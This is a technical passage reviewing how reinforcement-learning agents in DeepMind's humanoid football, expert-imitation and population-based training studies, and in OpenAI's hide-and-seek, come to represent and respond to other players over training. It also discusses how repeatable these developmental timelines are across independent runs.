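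*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also charts scores through training, both for a single attempt and for the last of 13. The gap between the two shows how the ability to learn from earlier attempts develops, but the paper does not track what the agent's memory contained during training. Tracking this would require different tests from those of 2021. AdA receives its last reward, the time left and whether it is holding an object as inputs, so finding these facts in its network would mean little. Its memory also stores activity from up to 1,800 past steps in the standard version, so a researcher would have to decide how much of it to probe.

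*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a different kind of agent, built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. The agent learns to play commercial 3D games mostly from recordings of people, and it produces written reasoning and conversation as well as keyboard and mouse actions. The researchers measure how well it carries out tasks, including in games it was not trained on. They note that in one of these, *Minecraft*, it may be able to use what Gemini has already learned about the game's appearance and vocabulary. Many concepts would probably be decodable from such an agent before it played at all, so a timeline of its game training would mainly show how it learned to act on them.

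Two 2025 studies, Bush and colleagues' on Sokoban and Simmons-Edler and colleagues' on ForageWorld, track what can be decoded during training, but in two-dimensional grid worlds. The 13 saved checkpoints of the generation 5 agent would allow a similar analysis in XLand. However, a new generation begins by imitating a skilled teacher, so competent behaviour could appear before the network represents much about the game. The relation predictor also learns from correct answers throughout training, so showing which facts become decodable through reinforcement learning and imitation alone would require an agent trained without it.

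## Humanoid football players and imitating agents: two further training records

The Capture the Flag and XLand papers do not measure how much an agent's actions change when another player moves, or how this sensitivity develops during training. Two other DeepMind studies come closer to this. In one, simulated humanoids learned to play football in pairs, and in the other, agents learned a route by following an expert.

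### Three stages of football training

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) describe two-a-side matches on a pitch where the ball rebounds from the edges. A version of the paper appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022. The footballers in the group's 2019 study had very simple bodies, but these humanoids have 56 joint movements, and the agent chooses a target position for each one every 30 milliseconds.

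The agents receive the positions and velocities of the ball, the goalposts and the other players as numbers rather than images. Unlike FTW agents, they therefore have information about a teammate from the first step, even when the teammate is behind them.

The designers divided the training into three stages.

| Stage | What the agents practise | Other players? | What the next stage uses |
|---|---|---|---|
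| 1 | Copying 1 hour 45 minutes of recorded movements by human footballers | No | A motor module |
| 2 | Four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target | No | Four drill priors |
| 3 | Full matches, in a population of 16 | Yes | |

The motor module is a network that turns 60 numbers, which Liu and colleagues call a motor intention, into movements of the joints. It stays fixed after stage 1, so a beginner that picks intentions at random moves somewhat like a person instead of twitching.

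A drill prior is a network that imitates the best agent in one drill without knowing that drill's target. The footballers start stage 3 with new networks, and their training penalises them for moving away from a mixture of the four priors. The penalty has an upper limit:

$$D_{KL}\Big[\pi \,\Big\|\, \sum_i \beta_i \mu_i\Big] \le \min_i \big(D_{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \mu_i] - \log \beta_i\big)$$

Here π is the footballer's policy, μ*i* are the priors and β*i* their weights. With four equal weights, a player that matches any one prior exactly incurs a penalty of at most log 4, or about 1.39, so it can switch from running to shooting with little penalty. But none of the priors receives information about other players. A player that adjusts its kick to suit a teammate's position may incur a larger penalty, because no prior does this. The penalty therefore slightly discourages players from responding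 to others, although population-based training could reduce the penalty's weight.

### From chasing the ball to sharing the work

In stage 3, the players receive rewards for scoring, for moving the ball towards the opposing goal, and for running towards the ball when they are their team's closest player to it. They lose reward when they concede a goal, and they receive none for passing. The researchers tested saved copies of the players from 16 points in training against the same 13 opponents, so the changes below do not come from stronger opposition.

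| Time in stage 3 | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | Players get up after 80% of falls |
| 10 hours | Players are upright 75% of the time |
| About 24 hours (1.5 billion steps) | Running speed and ball control have risen quickly, but teammates crowd around the ball; under 20% of passes travel more than 10 metres |
| Six weeks (80 billion steps) | Division of labour is above 0.85; 6% of touches are passes, and about 40% of passes travel more than 10 metres |

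Division of labour measures how well teammates avoid crowding:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of time when both teammates are within 2 m of the ball}}{\text{share of time when at least one is}}$$

If at least one teammate is near the ball for 60% of a match and both are near it for 15%, the score is 0.75. The score fell during the first day, as both players learned to run to the ball, and then rose. Liu and colleagues divide stage 3 into two phases at this turning point, which came less than 2% of the way through. By the end, one player usually went for the ball while the other often headed up the pitch.

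The passing figures are weaker evidence of teamwork. Any two consecutive touches by different teammates count as a pass, even if the ball reaches the second player by chance. Passes may also get longer because players kick harder.

The researchers also used a measure from human football analysis, off-ball scoring opportunity, which estimates how likely a player without the ball is to receive it and score. This measure rose significantly in the second phase. But they refitted its estimate of scoring chances at each point in training, so better shooting could raise the measure even if players stood in the same places.

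### What the footballers respond to

A more direct test measures how much each object on the pitch influences a player. Liu and colleagues took a game situation, moved one object to a random place, and compared the player's probability distributions over actions before and after. They call the average difference counterfactual policy divergence:

$$\text{CPD}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_{b'}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_b)\,]\big]$$

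The situations *s*<sub>b</sub> and *s*<sub>b'</sub> differ only in the position of object *b*. After about five hours of stage 3, the ball's influence was 40 times the teammate's and 700 times that of either opponent. After 80 billion steps, the ratios had fallen to less than 5 for the teammate and about 10 for either opponent. The other players' influence also rose in absolute terms, so reduced attention to the ball was not the only reason the ratios fell.

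These ratios make the early players look more indifferent to their teammates than they were. The agent draws its motor intention from a bell curve. If moving an object shifts the centre of that curve by δ and leaves its width σ unchanged, the divergence is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and so grows with the square of the shift. On that assumption, the ball shifted a player's intentions about 6 times as far as the teammate did after five hours, and about twice as far at the end. For an opponent, the ratio of the shifts fell from about 26 to about 3.

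This test gives stronger evidence than a probe does. Only one position changed, so any difference in the player's choice of action must come from that change, which means the player uses the information. But the researchers ran the test on the first step of a game, with the recurrent network in a random state, so it does not measure memory. It also does not show whether the response is useful, because moving out of a teammate's way counts as much as passing to it.

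A separate test measured passing. One player starts deep in its own half with the ball, its teammate waits on the left or right wing near the halfway line, and two defenders stand in the centre. The score is 1 if the player kicks forwards towards the teammate's side, 0 if it kicks forwards towards the other side, and 0.5 if the first kick goes backwards or a defender reaches the ball first. A player that ignored its teammate would average 0.5.

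The score dropped below the chance level of 50% early in training and later reached only 60%. A player that consistently kicks away from its teammate, as the early drop implies, is already responding to that teammate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the players were trying not to obstruct each other. If so, they took some account of their teammates before they learned to cooperate with them.

In the same situation, the researchers compared the player's estimate of future goals with the ball's direction. For roughly the first ten hours of training, the estimate tended to be lower when the ball was travelling towards the teammate's wing. The correlation then turned positive, but division of labour began to improve only after about 24 hours. So the players began to value a ball heading towards their teammate before they stopped crowding around it.

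That order is only weak evidence that knowledge comes before behaviour. The agent learns its estimate from the results of its games, so the estimate would rise as soon as teammates became able to score, whether or not any player intended to pass. The final correlation was only 0.2 to 0.4, so the ball's direction accounted for 4% to 16% of the variation in the estimates. Sharing out the work is also a different behaviour from passing, and the researchers do not say when the passing score rose above 50%.

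### What a probe finds in a trained footballer

Liu and colleagues also repeated DeepMind's Capture the Flag analysis on their best agent. They fitted linear probes to its internal state and, for comparison, to five consecutive steps of its raw observations. The table gives the balanced accuracy for some of the facts they tested.

| Fact | From the observations | From the internal state |
|---|---|---|
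| The agent is the player closest to the ball | 65% | 88% |
| Its teammate is the player closest to the ball | 62% | 84% |
| Its teammate is on the ground | 87% | 79% |
| An opponent is on the ground | 85% | 68% |

The network makes it easier to read who is closest to the ball, which matters for deciding who should go for it, but harder to read whether another player has fallen, perhaps because the agent has little use for that fact.

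The researchers did not probe an untrained network, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from training. Finding the closest player means comparing distances, which a linear probe cannot do well from coordinates, and even an untrained network's random combinations of the coordinates might make this easier. The researchers also split individual moments at random between the fitting and test sets, so moments 30 milliseconds apart could end up in different sets. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided this problem by putting each game entirely in one set.

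None of these facts is tied to a particular point in training. The closest evidence is a comparison of five agents from the best population, with Elo ratings from 800 to 1,250. Probes predicted future events more accurately from the internal states of the stronger agents, but this result averages over all the facts tested, so it does not show when information about teammates became easier to read.

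### Could the footballers have noticed each other sooner?

The footballers became much more responsive to other players after learning to run, get up and control the ball. Capture the Flag agents developed in a broadly similar order, with facts about their own base becoming decodable before facts about their teammate.

In football, the designers imposed part of this order. Agents could not learn about teammates in the first two stages because they had none. In stage 3, every match had four players and the agents received the players' positions from the start, so the schedule no longer prevented them from becoming sensitive to teammates. The passing test suggests that some sensitivity existed within the first hours, but it was probably of little use then. A player gains nothing from a good pass if its teammate is lying on the ground, while running to the ball earns a reward immediately.

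In one experiment, the researchers changed these incentives by training other populations with extra rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out across the pitch. These players were somewhat weaker overall, and the ball moved towards the opposing goal about 30% more slowly, but most other measures of behaviour hardly changed. The researchers do not report whether these players began to respond to their teammates earlier.

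Capture the Flag had no solo stage, so FTW agents had a teammate from their first game. A tenth of the way through training, it was possible to decode whether that teammate held the flag. Having a teammate from the start could also have made the agents sensitive to one sooner, although they first had to recognise the teammate in a picture. The footballers did not have to do this, but they would if they were given a first-person view, which Liu and colleagues propose as a next step. They expect it to encourage new behaviour, such as running backwards. It might also delay teamwork, because players would have to learn to look for each other. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes the same kind of motor module in a humanoid that carries objects using vision and in a real robot that dribbles a ball, but neither example involves a teammate.

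### Learning a route from an expert

In the football study, agents learned individual skills before they learned to work together. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which an agent cannot learn the task without another player.

The game takes place in a simulated 3D world with several coloured spheres. The agent has to visit them in a particular order, over and over, but nobody gives it the order. It earns 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one, and the first sphere it enters always earns a point. The order also works in reverse, so an agent that guesses has a chance of

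$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

of picking a rewarded order of *n* spheres. That is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five. A scripted expert knows the order and walks the route. In most of the training, the expert appears and disappears at random, so the agent has to remember what it has seen.

The agent senses its surroundings with 196 simulated laser beams, which detect the type and distance of whatever they hit. Whenever the expert is present, the agent's LSTM must also predict the expert's position relative to the agent, a side task that Bhoopchand and colleagues call the attention loss. The designers therefore trained the agent directly to represent the other player, which DeepMind did not do for a teammate's position in Capture the Flag.

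The researchers measure how much the agent gains from the expert with a score they call CT, for cultural transmission:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{F + H - 2S}{2E}$$

*E* is the expert's score. *F*, *H* and *S* are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout, when it leaves halfway, and when it is absent. The table shows four hypothetical agents with an expert that scores 20.

| Agent | Expert stays | Expert leaves halfway | No expert | CT |
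|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows less well, remembers most of the route | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Solves the task alone | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

### Four phases

In a simple version with four spheres on flat, empty ground, Bhoopchand and colleagues describe four phases of training:

1. The agent learns to move and explores, but its score hardly improves.
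2. It learns to follow the expert, and CT rises to 0.75.
3. It learns to remember the route after the expert has gone, and CT approaches 1.
4. It learns to find the order by trial and error, so CT falls towards 0 while its score keeps rising.

By the last phase, the agent does better than the expert, partly because the expert walks to the centre of each sphere when touching the edge would be enough.

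The boundary between following and remembering is less certain than the list suggests. An agent can reach 0.75 by following imperfectly and remembering fairly well, as the third row of the table shows. The preprint *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) acknowledges that CT does not separate these cases well. A CT near 0 shows only that the expert no longer improves the agent's score, and the agent may still notice the expert.

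The researchers also trained agents without parts of the method, in a version of the task with five spheres. Agents without an expert scored nothing and learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Agents with an expert but without the attention loss also scored nothing, even though their sensors could detect the expert. So the agents needed an objective that made the network represent the expert in order to learn to follow it. This does not prove that a particular representation causes the following, because removing an objective can change much else in the network.

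### Neurons for the expert and for the goal

Bhoopchand and colleagues found two kinds of selective neuron in their agents' memory. They found the first by fitting a classifier to predict from the agent's internal state whether the expert was present, then picking the neuron with the largest weight. The activity of this "social neuron" clearly differs depending on whether the expert is present. The classifier was much less accurate on agents trained without the attention loss, which suggests that the loss helped to produce this signal.

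They found the second kind, the "goal neuron", by looking for units whose activity varied over an episode. It is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere is the right one.

The paper's main text does not report when in training either neuron appeared. The researchers saved copies of the agent at regular intervals to test its behaviour, so they could have applied the same classifier to each copy to see whether the network signalled the expert's presence before the agent began to follow. It probably did, since the attention loss encourages this from the start, but an order produced by that loss would reveal little about what agents learn from reward alone.

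The researchers also altered the data to test how much the classifier relied on the social neurons. They measured the effect on the classifier's accuracy, so the test does not show whether the agent itself uses those neurons.

The agent's behaviour is evidence that it uses information from the expert. Since every route works in both directions, the researchers had the expert demonstrate one direction and recorded which one the agent took. In 1,000 trials, every complete correct circuit went in the demonstrated direction. When the expert showed a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating it, even though it lost points. An agent that had worked out the order for itself would not do this. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it never had a reason not to follow one.

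### Following as a step towards independence

Like the footballers, the imitating agent had to learn to move before it could follow anyone. But it learned to solve the task alone only after it had learned to follow, so sensitivity to the other player came after individual competence only if competence means being able to move. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, an agent can find and carry a flag without help from its teammate.

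This sensitivity took time to develop, even though the expert was there from the beginning and the attention loss rewarded the network for tracking it. In a longer experiment, which began with small, simple worlds, the agent did not learn from the expert until about 100 hours in. The researchers then made the worlds larger and rougher and the expert less reliable. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent's ability to learn from demonstrations in test worlds then dipped, and that the system stopped adding difficulty until this ability recovered at around 150 hours.

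The training scheme had more influence on when the agent stopped needing the expert. This experiment adjusted the difficulty automatically, widening the range of tasks when CT was high and narrowing it when CT was low. CT stayed between 0.75 and 0.85, so the agent remained dependent on demonstrations. In a simpler experiment that enlarged only the world, CT stayed above 0.7 and the agent never reached the fourth phase, although it had become independent when the tasks were fixed.

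This suggests another possible reason why Capture the Flag agents mostly stopped following their teammates. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the change to better coordination, but following may also have helped weaker agents reach the flags, and stopped being useful once they could find the way themselves. The maps changed from game to game but did not get steadily harder, so the agents had the chance to learn to navigate without a guide. Researchers could test this by pairing copies of the FTW agent saved at different points in training with a skilled teammate on larger, more confusing maps, and seeing whether the later copies start following again.

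## How far the timelines agree across agents

A timeline from one training run may not hold for another, because each network starts from random weights and learns from random games. In a second run, an agent might learn the same facts in a different order, or in the same order but much later. DeepMind trained many agents, but most records of their development come from one agent or one population.

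### What the researchers repeated

| Record | Whose development it shows |
|---|---|
| Capture the Flag: decodable facts, selective neurons, behaviour clusters, reward weights, memory use | "The FTW agent" |
| Capture the Flag: Elo rating | The FTW population |
| Capture the Flag: learning rate, τ, and the weight of the penalty that keeps the two networks' distributions close | Mean and standard deviation across the population |
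| XLand: training without parts of the method | The median agent, with the best and the worst |
| XLand: shift in the training tasks | One agent from each population |
| XLand: the 13 checkpoints that played one another | One agent |

In Capture the Flag, the records for the whole population cover skill and settings, not knowledge or behaviour. "The FTW agent" could be one fixed member of the population, the best member at each point in training, or an average. If it is the best member at each point, the timeline combines measurements from different agents.

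Whether a chart shows one agent or an average affects how to read the rise and fall of teammate following. Suppose every agent goes through a phase of following that lasts 50,000 games, and these phases begin at random points over 300,000 games. A chart of one agent would show a tall, narrow peak, but a chart of the average would show a long, low plateau, because only about one agent in six would be following at any time. A sharp peak in the average would mean that the agents went through the phase at about the same time.

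The spread in agents' settings is weak evidence of how far their timelines agree. Learning rates started between 0.00001 and 0.005, a 500-fold range, but an agent that copies another also takes its learning rate, changed by at most 20%. Copying would therefore narrow the spread even if the learning rate did not affect play.

Stooke and colleagues plot a band between the best and worst XLand agents, but only for scores. Such a band tends to be wider when there are more agents. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between best and worst averages 2.8 standard deviations with eight agents and 4.1 with 30. The band also doesn't show whether the same agent keeps the highest score, or which skills each agent has.

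The XLand comparison that used eight separate agents instead of population-based training comes close to a set of independent runs. The agents still imitated the same teacher, and their different settings would make them differ more than eight runs with identical settings. But comparing the width of their band of scores with the full method's would give a rough idea of how much the copying between agents in population-based training evens out the scores.

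### Copying and shared ancestry

An agent that copies all of another agent's weights also copies any selective neurons. Suppose the neuron for "my teammate has the flag" forms in one agent at 170,000 games, and that agent's descendants fill the population by 200,000 games. A researcher who examined all 30 agents would find the neuron in every one, even though it had formed only once.

Inheritance can be detected by checking whether the same unit tracks the same fact in different agents. Units in the same layer start out interchangeable, so two unrelated networks with 256 units per layer would have only a 1 in 256 chance of storing the fact in the same unit. If unit 37 tracks the teammate in all 30 agents, they almost certainly inherited it. Applying a probe fitted to one agent to another would be a broader test, because it should work well only if the two networks are closely related.

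Copying spreads behaviour in the same way. In their 2017 paper on population-based training, Jaderberg and colleagues say one benefit of the method is that when one agent is lucky in exploring its environment, copying quickly passes the results on to others. This helps performance, but it means 30 agents with the same skill may represent one discovery.

A simple model illustrates how soon a population can come to share one ancestor. Take *N* agents, and at each step replace one at random with a copy of another, regardless of skill. Now trace the final population's ancestry backwards. While there are *k* separate lines of descent, a replacement joins two of them only if both the agent that copied and the agent it copied from belong to those lines. This has probability *k*(*k* − 1)/*N*(*N* − 1), and the average wait is one divided by that. Adding up the waits from *N* lines down to one gives

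$$\sum_{k=2}^{N}\frac{N(N-1)}{k(k-1)} = N(N-1)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) = (N-1)^2$$

With 30 agents, this is 29², or 841 replacements. The actual number varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 470. Most of the original lines die out early, and more than half of the replacements happen when only two lines are left.

| Original lines left | Replacements, on average | Replacements per agent | Games played, if every agent copies once per 1,000 games |
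|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 145 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 406 | 14 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 841 | 28 | 28,000 |

The last column uses the fastest copying that the 1,000-game burn-in allows. At that rate, all 30 agents would usually share an ancestor well before 45,000 games, when the fact about the teammate could already be decoded. If each agent instead copied only once every 16,000 games, the population would reach 841 replacements by the end of training. These figures are only illustrative, because the real rate of copying is unknown and the agents did not copy at random.

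Selection usually shortens the time it takes for the agents to share an ancestor. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of population-based training, models the chance of copying from an agent as proportional to *e* raised to the power of its fitness. If one agent's fitness is 1 higher than that of the other 29, the chance that a given copy comes from it rises from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 12. If its descendants keep this advantage and its line doesn't die out by chance early on, the line grows to 29 of the 30 agents after about seven rounds of copying per agent. When copying is random, the agents take nearly 30 rounds to share an ancestor.

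Selection can also preserve several lineages of agents. If three types of agent beat each other in a cycle, like the football teams in Liu and colleagues' 2019 study, each type does well when the type it beats is common. A copying threshold could also let two lineages survive side by side. If an agent copies only a rival that would beat it 70% of the time, copying stops once the agents are about equally strong.

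### Family trees from real populations

The 2017 paper includes family trees for a population of agents playing Atari games and a population of networks that generate images. In both, every member of the final population descends from a single member of the first. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that this happens because a network copies only one other network at a time, so the number of original lines can fall but never rise. They add that large branches survived for a long time before one line took over.

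Each of the 45 networks in the image population had 200 opportunities to copy another, one every 5,000 steps in a run of a million. If the bottom fifth, or nine networks, copied each time, there were about 1,800 replacements. Under the random model, it takes an average of 44², or 1,936, replacements for all the networks to descend from a single ancestor. So a single ancestor by the end would not have been surprising even if skill had played no part in the copying.

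However, related agents are not identical. In the Atari tree, some agents scored much worse than the agent they came from, even late in training. Two agents in the Capture the Flag population could also have diverged after their last common ancestor, particularly if they separated early.

The value of examining more agents from one population depends on how similar their timelines are. Let *r* be the correlation between two members' dates for learning a fact, measured over many repeated populations. For estimating the average date, *N* agents from one population are worth as much as

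$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent agents. Thirty agents are worth about eight if *r* is 0.1, two if it is 0.5, and barely more than one if it is 0.9. A single population can't reveal *r*, because that takes several populations to compare.

*r* would probably be above zero even without copying, because the agents play with and against one another. A strong new attack by one agent gives all the others a reason to defend at about the same time.

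XLand's five generations are not independent repeats. Each generation started with a new network, so no neurons carried over, but habits could still pass from one generation to the next through imitation. If the best agent of generation 1 happened to learn to throw objects around when it was stuck, that habit could reach generation 5.

### Separate populations at DeepMind

The Capture the Flag research included separate populations. Jaderberg and colleagues trained the full FTW agent and four simpler versions in two series of experiments, one on indoor maps and one on outdoor maps. The 2019 account also describes a separate set of agents with delayed vision.

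The timelines of knowledge and behaviour probably come from indoor training, because the behaviour features include corridors and empty rooms, which only the indoor maps have. A timeline for the outdoor agents would have helped test whether room colour explains why agents learned about their own base first, since the paper describes red and blue base rooms only for indoor maps. If outdoor agents learned in the same order, room colour would be a less likely explanation.

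With only one run of each version, a chance difference can look like an effect of design. For example, camping in the opposing base appeared only in the two-speed FTW agents. If camping appeared by chance in half of all populations of either design, there would be a 25% chance of seeing it only in the two-speed agents when comparing one population of each. The two-speed design may still be the reason, but finding the same difference across repeated populations would be much stronger evidence for that.

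The 2017 paper shows how much repeated populations can differ. On four Atari games, the researchers trained each population three times and recorded the score of its best agent. The table gives the mean and reported spread across the three repeats for two of the games.

| Game | Populations of 10 | Populations of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| *Amidar* | 1,511 ± 400 | 2,752 ± 81 |
| *Gravitar* | 4,110 ± 225 | 4,481 ± 540 |

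In *Amidar*, the spread across three repeats fell from 26% of the mean to 3% in the larger populations. In *Gravitar*, it rose from 5% to 12%. Three repeats are too few to measure a spread well, but the results suggest that whether a population of 30 is typical depends on the game. The figures also compare only final scores, and two populations can reach the same score after learning in different orders.

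The football and imitation studies provide some indirect evidence. The extra populations that Liu and colleagues trained with teamwork rewards played in much the same style as the original one, so the style does not seem to depend on one particular population. This comparison does not show when each stage occurred, however. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents learned to follow an expert in more than one run, but the runs differed in their tasks as well as their random starts, so they cannot show how much the timing would vary if only the random start changed.

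### Three runs of hide and seek

OpenAI's research on hide and seek has better evidence about repeated training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

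The researchers used neither population-based training nor evolving rewards. All agents in a run shared one network, so there was no copying between members. The three main runs were independent. The researchers describe six phases.

| Phase | New behaviour | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
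| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later |

Baker and colleagues plot each of the three runs and their average, but they describe one sequence and give one set of episode counts. Elsewhere in the paper, the standard agent takes 132.3 million episodes to reach phase 4, 20% more than the 110 million in the description. The two figures may be based on different definitions of reaching the phase, or come from different runs. In either case, the episode counts are only approximate.

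Agreement on the order of these phases is less surprising because some skills are useful only after others have appeared. Seekers have no reason to climb into a shelter until hiders build one, and hiders have no reason to lock up ramps until seekers use them. Six unrelated skills could appear in 720 orders, but these dependencies rule out nearly all of them. The facts that agents learn in Capture the Flag depend on each other less strictly. An agent could learn to recognise when its teammate has the flag before it recognises the opposing base, so finding the same order in separate populations would be more informative.

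The first four phases also appeared in the same order in a simpler world with one fixed room, and in a version of the game where hidden hiders could earn extra reward from food. Ramps could not be locked in the simpler world, so hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them. This served the same purpose as locking it, but a narrowly defined probe or behaviour cluster could fail to detect it.

With less random variation in the training worlds, the later phases disappeared.

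| Team size | Boxes | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 2 |

In the last case, the second phase also differed, with hiders running away and using boxes as movable shields. The sequence therefore depends on both the game and its training worlds. The Capture the Flag timeline may similarly depend on its random maps.

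*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to the game with a pretrained agent that can reason about what happened in a game and revise how it acts. In a recorded run of several rounds, each with five games, the agent developed strategies that mirror the main milestones of 2019. This suggests that the game itself favours these strategies, although the agent's pretraining may already have covered ramps, shelters and perhaps the 2019 results. The run took a tiny fraction of the original number of games, so it is not a guide to when the strategies emerge.

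### Knowledge that comes and goes

Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six phases on other tasks. In one test, which works much like a probe, the agent watches six boxes move left or right until they disappear behind a wall. The researchers freeze the agent's network and train a classifier on its recurrent state to predict how many boxes went each way.

The phase 1 agent did extremely well on this test, better than agents from any later phase. The ability to keep track of hidden boxes became harder to read from the network as the agents learned to use tools. By contrast, scores on a task that required returning to a starting point improved from phase to phase, and the phase 6 agent did 20% better than the phase 1 agent. Listing facts in the order they first become decodable would miss the loss of the first ability.

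The researchers averaged these results over three random seeds, but they describe testing "a policy" from each phase. If the seeds apply only to the later training, they show how much the test varies for one hide-and-seek agent, but not whether an agent from a second hide-and-seek run would also lose the ability to count boxes. Probe results have the same limit, because three-fold cross-validation repeats the measurement without retraining the agent.

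### Agreement in order and in timing

Two populations can learn facts in the same order but at different points in training. The table gives hypothetical numbers of games that each fact took to reach half of its total gain in AUC.

| Fact | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In my own base | 4,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| In the opposing base | 8,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| I have the flag | 15,000 | 40,000 | 14,000 |
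| My teammate has the flag | 30,000 | 95,000 | 45,000 |
| I will soon tag an opponent | 40,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement in order. If *d* is the difference between a fact's ranks in two populations and *n* is the number of facts,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones. A and B have a correlation of 1, although B takes about three times as long to learn everything. C's dates are much closer to A's than B's are, but two neighbouring pairs of facts have swapped places, so the correlation between A and C is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five facts, random orders would agree at least that well about 7% of the time.

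Whether two training runs agree on timing can depend on whether the researcher counts hours, updates or episodes. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, each update of the network normally used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of episodes needed to reach phase 4, but larger batches took much less clock time because they needed fewer updates. Training never succeeded with batches of 16,000 or 8,000.

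Small changes to the rules had larger effects. In one variant, hiders had to build a shelter big enough to cover every place where food could appear. They learned this after 45 billion samples when the food region was a fifth as wide as the play area, and after 15 billion when it was a sixth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. In another variant, in which hiders guarded food, they learned to trap the seekers in a corner after 35 billion to 140 billion samples, depending on when the game penalised them for going near the walls.

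The broad order in which knowledge emerges, from bases to flags to teammates, is likely to be much more repeatable than the specific points at which knowledge of the teammate's flag appeared (45,000 games) and the single neuron appeared (200,000 games).

### An experiment with independent populations

Researchers could measure the agreement directly by training several Capture the Flag populations from separate random starts and saving a copy of every agent after the same numbers of games. The early copies should be closely spaced, for example at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000 games, because agents probably learn many of the facts in that period. Facts that become decodable in the interval between the same two copies would have to share a rank.

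The researchers would run the same recorded games through every network and fit the same linear probes to each. They would date each fact by when its probe reached half of its gain over the untrained network. The ranking should use only the 40 questions about the present, because the five versions of each question are closely related and using all 200 features would exaggerate the amount of evidence.

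Three rank correlations would then be informative:

- **The same agent, with probes fitted on different games.** This measures the noise in the method. If an agent's order correlates only 0.9 with itself, a correlation of 0.85 between populations is close to the best possible.
- **Two agents from the same population.** This includes the effects of copying and shared opponents.
- **Two agents from different populations.** This shows how repeatable the order is.

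A correlation of 0.9 within populations and 0.4 between them would mean that most of the agreement came from shared history. To compare timing, the researchers could first rescale each population's dates by a single factor to adjust for its overall speed. In the table above, this would make the dates for A and B nearly match, because B is slower by nearly the same factor for every fact.

How far the results generalise would depend on the number of populations, not the number of agents. Suppose knowledge of the teammate's flag comes before teammate following in every population the researchers train. With three populations, the true share of populations with this order could still be as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level. The lower limit is 55% with five populations and 74% with ten. Training 30 more agents in the same population would not raise these limits.

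Comparing the early facts across populations would take a manageable amount of training. Five populations trained for 45,000 games each would play half as many games in total as the one original run of 450,000. Following became common only around the middle of training, so comparing when it emerged with when the teammate fact emerged would require training each population for at least half of the full run.
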